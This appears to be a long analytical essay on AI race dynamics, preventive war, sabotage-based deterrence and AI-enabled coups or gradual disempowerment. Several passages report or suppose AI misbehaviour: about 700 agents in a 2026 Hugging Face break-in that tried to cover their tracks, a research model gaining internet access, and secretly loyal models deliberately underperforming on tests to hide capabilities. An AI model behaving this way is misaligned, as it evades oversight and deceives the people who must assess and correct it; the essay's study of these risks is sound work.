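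Katzke and Futerman describe a case in which racing is rational. Suppose the United States is close to building superintelligence and estimates a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also estimates that if it stops, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control. A government concerned only with its own survival would go ahead. Changing its decision requires lowering the chance that China builds superintelligence, which is why Katzke and Futerman want states to agree on restraint and verify each other's compliance.

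They think verification could work because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. The break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 casts some doubt on this. The models behind it were OpenAI's newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI was still testing internally, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). If a company develops its most advanced systems alongside the products it sells, inspectors may find it hard to tell where the civilian work ends.

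Rivals might also bargain with each other. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes enforce itself, because each side would lose something by breaking it. When the rewards of being ahead are high, whether the pact works depends on the size of the gap between the rivals.

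Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a state's decision to race makes its rivals more likely to race too. If so, American policy could raise or lower the 20 percent figure for China in the American example. They also doubt that the first state with AGI could dominate the others. If they are right, the case for racing is weaker, but so is Katzke and Futerman's argument, which also assumes that the first state could dominate.

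One argument for speed holds up better against this criticism. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge, when setting out the other side's case, that researchers may need very capable AI to learn how to make such AI safe, both as something to study and as an assistant. If so, slowing down AI would also slow down safety research. This is a good reason to build capable models at some point, but a weaker reason to race, because a race leaves less time to study each model before the next one arrives.

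### What companies did in 2025 and 2026

All these arguments start from the claim that competition makes developers less careful, and AI companies' own safety rules offer some evidence about it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and make sure that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of that period contained a similar clause. The rationale was that if a rival was already creating a serious danger, Anthropic would add little to it by lowering its own safeguards.

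These clauses show that both companies expected a rival's behaviour to put pressure on their safety standards and wanted permission to respond. They are not evidence that either company lowered a safeguard for this reason. The reasoning is still a concern, because several companies could each decide that their own contribution to the risk was small, and the contributions would add up. OpenAI's condition about overall risk would limit this if the company applied it strictly.

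OpenAI's conduct in 2026 suggests the opposite. On 18 August, Axios reported that the company would pause some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, as the company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* that November.

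The pauses show that a leading company can stop briefly without waiting for its rivals, so the pressure of a race can be resisted. But they are weak evidence that a company would give up its position for safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader can use its lead to take precautions, and a company that is months ahead of most competitors can lose two weeks and still be ahead of them. The September pause also followed a failure inside the company, which a developer has selfish reasons to fix. It may not have such reasons when the danger is mostly to other people.

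Between the two pauses, several AI executives called for the industry to slow down. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay arguing that developers must pace capability improvements "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". He also wanted independent auditors and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed that development should slow, Isaac (2026) reported in the *New York Times* article *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*.

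Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. That threat had become easier to imagine after the Hugging Face break-in, in which about 700 agents took part and tried to cover their tracks, according to ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026). A few days before Amodei's essay, the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

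The calls to slow AI development are good evidence that people who run leading AI companies consider the pace dangerous, or at least want to appear to, but much weaker evidence that anyone will slow down. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) noted that it was unclear how far the companies would go in imposing new limits. Katzke and Futerman regard even a public promise to hold back as a fairly weak commitment, and a company commits to less than that when it agrees that everyone should slow down.

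Executives' calls for a joint slowdown don't show whether the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. In both games, each side would rather that everyone held back than that everyone raced, so executives have reason to make such calls in either one. The test would be whether a company actually holds back once it believes that its rivals are doing so.

Companies may also support a slowdown out of self-interest, because one that applies to everyone could protect those already in front. When Amodei proposed mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. Such motives are hard to rule out from public statements, although Anthropic's self-interest doesn't explain why rivals would endorse a plan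 that favoured it.

Governments are racing too. President Trump responded to the calls by blaming "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, and *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) notes that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. Even a sincere agreement among a few American executives would not bind their own government, let alone China's.

### Does talk of a race create one?

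Some critics worry that people who describe a race help to start it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted in 2025 that a race to AGI was under way. By their definition, a country is racing only if reaching AGI first is the main goal of its AI policy, so ordinary competition over AI products does not qualify. But they saw the rhetoric moving toward a race. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. After that year's AI summit in Paris, Anthropic wanted future summits to focus on both the risks of AI and the need for democracies to "keep the lead".

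The harm from talk of winning the race depends on the game the rivals are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, it changes little, because each side would race anyway. In a trust dilemma, it can be self-fulfilling, because a government that hears its rival promise to win becomes less confident that the rival will hold back. Such talk may also increase enmity. By Armstrong and colleagues' formula, a team with a lead of 0.2 halves its safety level when enmity rises from 0.5 to 1.

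The reply is that the incentives to race exist whether or not anyone mentions them. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that the race will probably intensify as part of the wider US-China rivalry. Companies also compete for customers without politicians telling them they are in a race. And people who want to end a race have to be able to talk about it, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do.

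The objection applies more strongly to people who urge their own side to win than to people who describe the competition. It is also a good reason to check claims about a rival's progress. The American scientists who feared a German atomic bomb were right that Germany was a rival, but they overestimated how close it was to building one.

### Can competition reward safety?

Another objection is that a company may gain customers by being careful. A business will not keep using an AI agent that deletes its files. Companies can also compete on reputation. According to a TIME profile of Amodei, Anthropic was the first AI laboratory to commit to safety measures in proportion to a new model's risks before training it, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later made similar commitments. Amodei told the magazine that Anthropic had tried to make safety "a positive, rather than something that hurts us".

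If this is right, the formula c − s is too pessimistic, because it makes every precaution a handicap. Some precautions improve the product, so a sensible company would take them even in a race. Safety would conflict with speed only after the company had taken all of these.

Customer demand does not encourage many of the precautions that matter most for societal-scale risks. Customers reward a company for protecting them, but they have much less reason to pay for protecting strangers. A model that could help a terrorist build a biological weapon may work well for paying customers. Customers also cannot easily see whether a company has protected its models from foreign spies.

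The spread of safety commitments is encouraging, but a commitment requires little of a developer until a model becomes dangerous enough to trigger it. The clauses about rivals suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic were unsure they could keep their commitments if a competitor did not keep its own. Legal liability could help by making developers pay for the harm their models do to outsiders. More precautions would then be worth taking for commercial reasons alone, at least against harms a company could pay for without going bankrupt.

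## How could shifts in national power lead to war?

A race to build AI may leave one country much stronger than the others, and the others may attack before that happens. A government that expects to be weaker than its rival next year has a reason to fight now, even if it wants nothing the rival has. The danger of a power shift depends as much on its speed as on its size.

### What AI could add to a country's power

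In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect AI to change the basis of economic power. Wealth and population have long determined a state's influence, but a country with enough advanced chips could run AI agents in place of skilled workers. The number of chips it owned would then matter in much the same way as the size of its workforce does now.

They also describe two degrees of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals without neutralizing their nuclear deterrent, for instance with much better drones or a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could neutralize the deterrent too, leaving every other country at its mercy. AI might also transform intelligence work by finding hidden submarines or feeding an enemy elaborate deceptions.

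Such changes could come quickly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang point out that if AI systems took over AI research entirely and made it only ten times faster, they could fit a decade of progress into one year. Dafoe imagines a laboratory that expects superhuman abilities in fields such as cyber-operations within 6 to 24 months. A rival government that learned of this would have about that long to respond.

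The political scientist James Fearon doubts that inventions would turn into power so fast. In an essay for the collection from Perry World House and RAND, he imagines an AI with brilliant ideas for drone swarms. People would still have to build the factories, and an army would have to learn to use the drones, which takes thousands of decisions by people who want different things. This is a good reason to expect delay in weapons and military organisation, but it applies less to cyberattacks, which need no factories.

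It is also hard to predict who would gain. *National Power After AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares major inventions to changes in the environment, which can turn a weakness into a strength. Railways, for example, benefited countries rich in the raw materials for steel. AI that needs a lot of data may favour authoritarian states, which already collect data on their own people. So a government that counts its rival's chips and laboratories may still misjudge how strong the rival will become.

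### Why a rising state cannot promise restraint

War destroys wealth, so two states should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains how they can fail to reach one even when they understand each other perfectly. A state that is gaining power would like to promise that it will not exploit its future strength, but no world government can enforce the promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

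Suppose that a declining state and a rising state dispute a prize worth 1 a year, such as control of a trade route. A war would permanently decide who gets it, but each side would lose 0.1 a year from fighting. Both discount gains and losses by 10% for each year of delay. The prize is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 in total, and each side would lose a total of 1 from war. The declining state has a 0.6 chance of winning now, so fighting now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 to it.

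To keep the peace, the rising state has to offer the declining state at least 5, the value of fighting now. The most it can give up this year is the entire prize, which is worth 1. From next year on it will be stronger, and it will offer only what the declining state could get by fighting then. If the declining state's chance of winning falls to 0.55 by next year, fighting then will be worth 0.55 × 10 − 1 = 4.5, or 4.05 in today's terms. The best peaceful offer is therefore worth 1 + 4.05 = 5.05, slightly more than fighting now. If the chance falls to 0.2, fighting next year will be worth only 1, or 0.9 in today's terms, so the best peaceful offer is worth 1.9, which is too little to prevent war.

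| Declining state's chance of winning next year | Best peaceful offer | War now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 5.05 | 5 | Peace |
| 0.54 | 4.96 | 5 | War |
| 0.2 | 1.9 | 5 | War |

Both states do worse by fighting this war than they would by splitting the prize 60 to 40 forever, which would give the declining state 6 instead of 5 and the rising state 4 instead of 3. The split fails only because the rising state would demand more as soon as it could.

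Fearon's general condition for war is δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)². p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and next year, δ is the weight on next year (0.9 in the example), and c is the total damage the war does to the declining state. In the bad case, the left side is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.32 and the right side is 0.01.

Whether the decline leads to war depends on its speed. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning still falls from 0.6 to 0.2, but by 0.05 a year over eight years. In each of those years, the best peaceful offer is better for the state than war, so it declines without fighting. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derives the more general result that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next exceeds the surplus the two sides save by not fighting. A decade of AI progress squeezed into a year could cause a shift that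 large, if it changed who would win a war.

According to Fearon, the declining state in this model attacks because it fears the peace it would otherwise have to accept later, not because it expects an invasion. In 1914, German leaders worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary, their ally. Russia could have promised restraint, but Germany could not have relied on that promise once Russia had grown stronger. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but did not produce the First World War by itself, since they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down.

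One remedy is for the rising state to give away some of the sources of its new strength. European powers used to do this with territory, letting others make compensating gains when one of them expanded. Sharing AI chips or models might work the same way, although sharing the most capable models would also make them easier for terrorists to obtain.

The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests two other remedies. Better lie detection could show whether leaders meant to keep a treaty, and developers could build an AI that refuses to help its own country subjugate others. Both would be hard to rely on, because an honest leader may lose office, and a rival would have to check that the AI's owners had not secretly retrained it.

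### What rivals can and cannot see

Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes an objection by Debs and Monteiro. If a state becomes stronger by investing in weapons, and its rival can see the investment before it takes effect, the rival can threaten war in time. The state then has no reason to invest, and no war happens. On this view, preventive war requires secrecy or doubt as well as a power shift.

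The objection works only if a government could choose not to invest. That is more plausible for a secret weapons programme than for AI, which companies develop for commercial reasons. A country would find it much harder to give up a technology that its hospitals and banks also use.

A country's AI capabilities are also hard for others to judge. A satellite can photograph a data centre but, according to the forum post, cannot show which algorithms run inside. As models improve, developers may also keep their best ones private for longer.

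Secrecy can cause war in a simpler way, by leaving each side thinking it would win. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat it, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it struck at once. These estimates could not both be right. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but Fearon explains that it could not convey this to Russia, because the Russians would not have believed a boast and explaining how Japan planned to win would have spoiled the plan. A country with a secret AI-built cyberweapon would face the same problem, since showing the weapon to a rival would help the rival block it.

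### Threats to nuclear retaliation

Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that the worked example applies to the United States and China. In the example, war costs each side only 0.1 a year. If it cost the declining state 0.6 a year, fighting would be worth 0.6 × 10 − 6 = 0. This year's prize alone is worth 1, so the state would accept any decline rather than fight. A nuclear war would cost more than almost any prize is worth. The threat of nuclear retaliation therefore keeps the peace between rivals whose relative strength is changing, as long as both sides believe it.

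AI might weaken that belief. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang mention sensors that make the ocean "transparent" and reveal submarines, AI that locates mobile missile launchers, and missile defences good enough to stop any missiles that survive a first attack. A state with all of these could strike first and hope to escape retaliation. Its rival, knowing this, would be tempted to use its own weapons before losing them.

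The arithmetic of striking first resembles that of decline. Suppose two equally strong states dispute the same prize, and whichever attacks first wins with probability 0.7. Attacking is then worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 a year to each, so each needs at least 0.6 of the prize to hold back, and there is only 1 to share. If the first attacker won with probability 0.55 instead, each would need only 0.45, and an equal split would keep the peace. Powell treats this as another kind of power shift, because a state that decides not to attack gives its rival the chance to go first.

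Fearon found few historical cases this extreme. Even in July 1914, when leaders overestimated the benefit of attacking first, they did not conclude that war was inevitable whatever the diplomats agreed. He thinks the advantage of attacking first mostly makes other disputes harder to settle.

In his newer essay, Fearon also argues that AI will not reliably protect a country from nuclear retaliation. A disarming strike is enormously complex and has to work the first time, though nobody can rehearse it at full scale. The other side can disconnect its command systems from outside networks, use decoys or choose its routes of attack at random. If missile defences became too good, it could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities in advance. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon concludes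 that the race for military advantage from AI does not justify panic or preventive attacks.

This is the best argument against expecting a preventive war over AI, but it has two weak points. First, some of the countermeasures are alarming. Hiding bombs in each other's cities would risk accidents and theft, and Fearon accepts that efforts to restore deterrence could create new dangers. Second, the argument is about what AI can do, while governments act on what they believe it can do. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, stresses that fear of a disarming strike could prompt an attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. Miles Brundage adds that the nuclear powers took years of diplomacy to reach a fairly stable balance, while the position in AI could change within weeks or months.

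### Crises that move faster than leaders

A war could also start without anyone choosing it. Brundage calls one version a "flash war", after the stock-market flash crash of 2010. Automated systems on two sides respond to each other with increasing force, and serious fighting begins before any leader understands what is happening. In earlier crises, leaders had at least a little time to telephone the other side. Brundage thinks existing hotlines may be too slow, and in 2025 he saw no public evidence of much preparation for such a war.

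The comparison with the stock market is imperfect because trading firms let their programs buy and sell without human approval, while armies, as Brundage acknowledges, strongly prefer human control. He expects competition to weaken this preference, because an army that waits for approval may lose to one that doesn't.

People can also hand over a decision in practice, while still formally making it, by trusting what a machine tells them. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese article about the autumn 2026 talks between the United States and China, retells a CNN report, based on four sources, of an incident that spring. During the conflict between the United States and Iran, an intelligence analyst at US Special Operations Command used an AI chatbot to process information about a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear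 weapons to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces assembled to board the ship. At the last moment, a senior analyst reread the report and found that the intelligence did not hold up at all, and the military called off the operation.

The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter, so the account rests on CNN's unnamed sources. If it is accurate, there was time to check the chatbot's claim, and one person did. The near miss happened because people acted on the report before checking it, a mistake that becomes more likely as crises get faster and analysts have more machine-written reports to read. China would have known that the ship carried no such parts and could easily have taken the boarding for a deliberate provocation, though boarding one ship would not necessarily have led to war.

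### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states prevent dangerous power shifts by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each side could destroy the other. A state's bid for superintelligence endangers its rivals whether the state keeps control of the AI or loses it. The rivals therefore have a reason to attack the project, as Katzke and Futerman also argue. Knowing this, the state may not start the project.

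They describe a ladder of possible attacks that begins with espionage. The next step is covert sabotage, in which hackers or bribed insiders spoil a model's training, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear programme. The ladder then rises to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, missile strikes on the data centre itself, and finally wider hostilities.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think data centres are difficult to defend. Burying one could make construction take three to five times as long and push the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still get in. They also think trying to defend data centres would be unwise. In 1972 the superpowers agreed to limit missile defences because each was safer if the other felt vulnerable, and they want similar understandings about fortified data centres.

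Sabotage might keep the peace by replacing preventive war. In the worked example, a cyberattack that delays the rival's project could turn the sudden fall from 0.6 to 0.2 into a gradual one, and would do far less harm than a war. This only works if both sides see the attack as limited.

The MIRI team rates the risk of war under mutual sabotage as high. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, it argues that stability requires each side to see enough of the other's projects and be able to disrupt them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that spying is easy, since one undiscovered flaw in an iPhone or in the messaging program Slack would expose most companies. But a stolen message may not reveal whether a project is close to success. They also say that a state can expect sabotage if *any* rival finds its project unacceptable, so one mistaken intelligence report could be enough to trigger it.

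Governments would also have to distinguish a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary business. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the Perry World House and RAND collection, argue that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so checking the difference would require access to a state's military and economic secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a "cartel" that sets standards for making military systems recognisable. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang put more hope in AI inspectors, which could examine a data centre on site and report only whether it complied with the rules.

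Mueller points out that threats of retaliation lose their force when an attack is covert and nobody can identify the attacker. Training runs often go wrong for no obvious reason, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say could help a saboteur avoid detection. A government whose most important project has just failed might also blame a rival that did nothing.

The historical record offers limited support. The MIRI team lists three precedents: Allied sabotage of Germany's atomic programme in the Second World War, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's, which still produced a bomb. The Allies were already at war with Germany, and Iran and North Korea were far weaker than the United States, so none of these cases shows how a nuclear-armed equal would react.

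*Superintelligence Strategy* cites two other episodes as evidence that leaders consider preventive attacks. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to stop its rise, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place, so the examples are at least as good evidence of restraint.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who criticise racing, allow that "carefully crafted deterrence measures" might be a better choice than a race, alongside cooperation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not expect the standoff to last for decades, and hope that it will push states towards inspections. They argue convincingly that governments will be tempted to sabotage a threatening project, but their case that the result would be stable is weaker, because stability would require each side to recognise a dangerous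 project, strike only that project, and trust the other to understand why.

### Would faster development be safer?

Sarah Kreps, writing in the same collection as Fearon, disagrees with the usual view that a slower race is safer. She sees the danger in the long period before AGI arrives, when no government knows how far its rivals have got or what they intend. Each assumes the worst and arms itself, which alarms the others. From 1945 to 1962, similar uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. If AGI came quickly and others could observe it, this period would be shorter.

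Kreps also thinks AGI could calm crises once it existed. She pictures it more as a forecasting tool than a weapon. Before imposing a blockade, a government could simulate how its opponent would interpret the move. If rivals ran similar simulations, they might come to expect similar consequences. Countries would not need to be fully open, because published test results and figures on computing power would let others follow their progress without seeing their code.

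Transparency and speed are separate proposals, and the case for transparency is stronger. Transparency would help with the kind of mistake Russia made in 1904, and Debs and Monteiro's argument suggests that a visible build-up is easier to deter. Kreps admits that a state could lose out by opening up while its rival stays secretive. Transparency could also frighten a government by revealing that its rival was about to pull far ahead.

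The commitment problem, which does not depend on uncertainty, makes faster development look worse. In the worked example, both states have full information, and they still fight if the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.2 in a year. Spreading the same fall over eight years prevents the war. Faster development would make sense only if miscalculation were the greater danger, or if AI changed military power much less than Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect. Brundage objects to speed for other reasons, mainly that developers in a hurry neglect safety and security.

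Fearon raises a problem with military forecasts in general that also applies to shared simulations. There are no test data for a war between the United States and China, so a simulation must rest on assumptions, and it would be very hard to tell whether an AI's forecast was better than a human's or badly misleading. Kreps recognises that governments might treat such forecasts as neutral truth, and the chatbot's report about the Chinese ship suggests that this is a real danger.

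### How the United States and China behaved in 2026

The United States and China are guarding their AI technology from each other, which suggests that they already regard it as a source of national power. The United States restricts sales of its best AI chips to China. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) credits these controls with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, although Chinese companies have found ways to narrow the gap. On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 of its AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters.

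The draft would completely ban some exports. According to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, these include the core technology of AI agents that serve national defence and of large models trained on sensitive national data. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and the controls would not cover technology that is already public. China seems to want foreign customers for its AI without exporting the technology used to make it.

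The draft is weaker evidence that China sees AI as a weapon. It covers 40 technologies, and the other 17 are in solar power and biomedicine, which suggests a general policy of protecting valuable industries. The commerce ministry also says it wants to prevent misuse, such as AI that writes and modifies malicious software by itself. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports the official position that the revision is routine and doesn't target any particular country. But commercial motives alone don't easily explain a ban on exporting military AI agents, and Reuters had reported in July that officials were discussing limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models.

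Neither country has behaved like the declining state in the worked example, which attacks while it still can. One reason may be that neither expects a sudden decline. Huxiu cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points on a chatbot ranking, so users would prefer the American model only about 55 percent of the time. But such rankings measure how much people like a chatbot's answers, and they leave out unreleased models, which a worried government would most want to know about.

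The US and Chinese governments have also begun to treat AI as a shared danger. They had already agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. On 20 September 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the two sides proposed a system to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Presidents Trump and Xi then held a two-day summit in Washington, which *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes ended without a formal AI agreement.

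The governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions of the announcement, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) adds that the two governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Huxiu connects the channel with the false report about the cargo ship, which CNN had revealed two days before the New York meeting. Neither government has made that connection, and the dates alone are weak evidence for it.

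Both sides kept their competition out of the talks. According to Huxiu, the US trade representative said chip controls were not on the agenda. The talks went ahead although American agencies had accused six Chinese companies that month of copying American models. By late September the incident channel was still a concept, and the two sides had not settled who would decide whether an incident was a serious threat to national security.

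A working channel could prevent some wars that nobody wants. If American forces had boarded the cargo ship, a prompt explanation might have stopped China from retaliating. The channel could also help a government find out whether a failed training run was an accident or an attack, if the other side told the truth. It would help much less with the commitment problem, because a state about to become far stronger can promise restraint but cannot make the promise binding.

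## How could AI entrench authoritarian rule, and which other risks feed it?

Rulers can promise their citizens restraint, as rising states can promise it to other states, but there is little reason to believe the promise unless someone can enforce it. Within a country, the people who can enforce it are often those the ruler depends on. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, officials can leak or delay an order, and workers can strike. If AI did their jobs, a ruler could break the promise much more easily.

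*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) traces much of modern politics to this dependence. States that needed skilled workers and motivated armies had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even totalitarian states need people to staff their police. Oil-funded states, which political scientists call rentier states, are a partial exception. Their governments get money without taxing citizens and can use it to keep the army and the elite loyal, so they have less reason to listen to everyone else.

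AI could put other countries in a similar position. Suppose a crackdown sets off strikes that cut wages, and the taxes on them, by a third. A government that gets 60 percent of its revenue from taxes on wages loses a fifth of its income. If AI companies pay most of the taxes and taxes on wages supply only 6 percent of revenue, the government loses 2 percent.

### The tools of repression

Secret police can follow only as many people as their officers have time to watch, a limit AI could remove. Amodei warns that AI could analyze widely available data and infer "the innermost details of every citizen's life". American agencies can already buy data that people have shared with private companies, but until recently nobody could read it all. A government able to read it all might predict a protest and stop it before it began.

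AI could also tailor propaganda to each person over years. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* lists this among four tools that Amodei thinks autocracies could use against their citizens, along with mass surveillance, swarms of autonomous weapons, and AI advisers on strategy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that harmful ideologies have always been limited because a community that ruined itself for a doctrine could no longer spread it. AI systems could keep spreading a doctrine however badly its human followers fared. Tailored propaganda is the most speculative of the four tools because nobody knows how well years of it would work.

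Autonomous weapons and automated office work would replace soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, note that governments often have legal powers they cannot fully use because they lack staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could have every opponent's tax returns and building permits checked for violations while leaving supporters alone. The leader could also use it to replace the staff of an electoral commission, whose job is to check the leader's power.

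These tools could make a dictatorship very hard to remove. A dictator can fall to a popular revolt, a coup or a foreign army. Surveillance and autonomous weapons make a revolt less likely to succeed, and a dictator whose forces are machines has fewer officers who could stage a coup. Davidson and colleagues think new rulers could even replace the allies who helped them to power. AI systems might then keep pursuing a ruler's goals indefinitely, so the regime could outlive the ruler, an outcome called authoritarian lock-in. Other countries could still end the regime if it controlled only one state, so permanent lock-in is most plausible where the regime also dominates the rest of the world.

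### The sudden route: a coup with few accomplices

Davidson and colleagues describe how one person or a small group could seize control of a country, including an established democracy, using AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. They judged the AI systems of April 2025 too limited to help much with a coup.

A coup normally needs accomplices, and any of them could expose it. If each participant independently has a 1 percent chance of warning the government, a plot with ten participants stays secret with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent. With 60 participants the probability falls to 55 percent, and with 1,000 it is practically zero. Ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981, and 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967. These small coups could succeed because other forces did not intervene. Such attempts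 are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

AI could make accomplices unnecessary in three ways:

- **Open loyalty to a leader.** In one invented scenario, an army facing a tense crisis buys robot soldiers trained to obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody specifies which comes first, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders.
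- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company orders its AI developers to give the next generation of models a hidden allegiance. Those models pass it on to their successors, and eventually the army buys systems built by them.
- **Exclusive access.** A few officials or executives keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, hack or design weapons.

Exclusive access to advanced AI could be a large advantage. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company may have about 10²³ computing operations per second. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI became as efficient as a brain, the company would have enough computing power for between a million and 10 billion digital workers, and one person might direct them all.

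The three dangers reinforce one another. An executive whose AI developers are openly loyal can order them to make models secretly loyal, with nobody to stop it. A secretly loyal model could deliberately do badly on tests, so that outsiders underestimate the executive's AI capabilities.

Once an army uses fully autonomous weapons, a plotter could exploit a flawed chain of command, a secret loyalty or a shared software weakness. If the army has no such weapons, a plotter could build a private force in automated factories. This is the least plausible path, because Fearon's doubts about how fast AI could build drone factories apply even more to secret ones. An elected leader could also remove checks on their power one at a time without force, as leaders did in Hungary and Venezuela, and could use AI to find legal loopholes and win elections by large margins.

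Davidson and colleagues do not estimate how likely any of this is. They acknowledge that armies will be cautious about autonomous weapons. But a coup would not require a fully automated army, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power when the rest of the army stayed out.

They want developers to train AI to obey the law, armies to buy AI from several independent suppliers, and nobody to command enough military AI to stage a coup alone. They also want auditors to check models for hidden loyalties. They cite an experiment in which teams with access to a model's training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not. An audit may therefore fail if a company withholds the data. Amodei would also ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and might give courts an off switch for them.

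A determined leader could dismantle many of these safeguards on the way to power. Davidson and colleagues reply that most potential usurpers are probably opportunists, who would try to seize power only if they already had the means. A harder problem is deciding what a law-abiding AI system should do in a constitutional crisis, when a president and a court each accuse the other of breaking the law.

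### The slow route: gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe how authoritarian rule could become entrenched without anyone plotting it. They argue that economies, cultures and states mostly serve people because they cannot run without them. As AI replaces people in all three, that reason disappears, even if every AI system does what its owner wants.

In the economy, competition pushes firms to automate, as in Critch and Russell's production web. Expectations speed this up. If students think AI will soon do a job, fewer train for it, and employers then need AI to fill the gap. Kulveit and colleagues also present a simplified model in which wages rise during the early years of automation and collapse before it is complete. If the model is right, rising wages early on would not show that workers are safe from a later collapse.

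People increasingly get their news, advice and even friendship from AI, so they have less influence on one another's beliefs. AI also drafts laws and helps to apply them, until citizens need AI to understand the rules they live under. Elections might continue, but politicians would depend on AI for advice on which laws to pass and how to word them.

Each change can speed up the others. Companies that gain from automation can spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. Friendlier laws and attitudes then let them automate more and earn more.

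Some remedies also replace one problem with another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food after they lose their jobs. But this reverses the earlier relationship, in which the state depended on its citizens for money. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people's economic security would then rest entirely on the state's goodwill, just as they were losing their means of influencing it. They do not conclude that governments should withhold the money.

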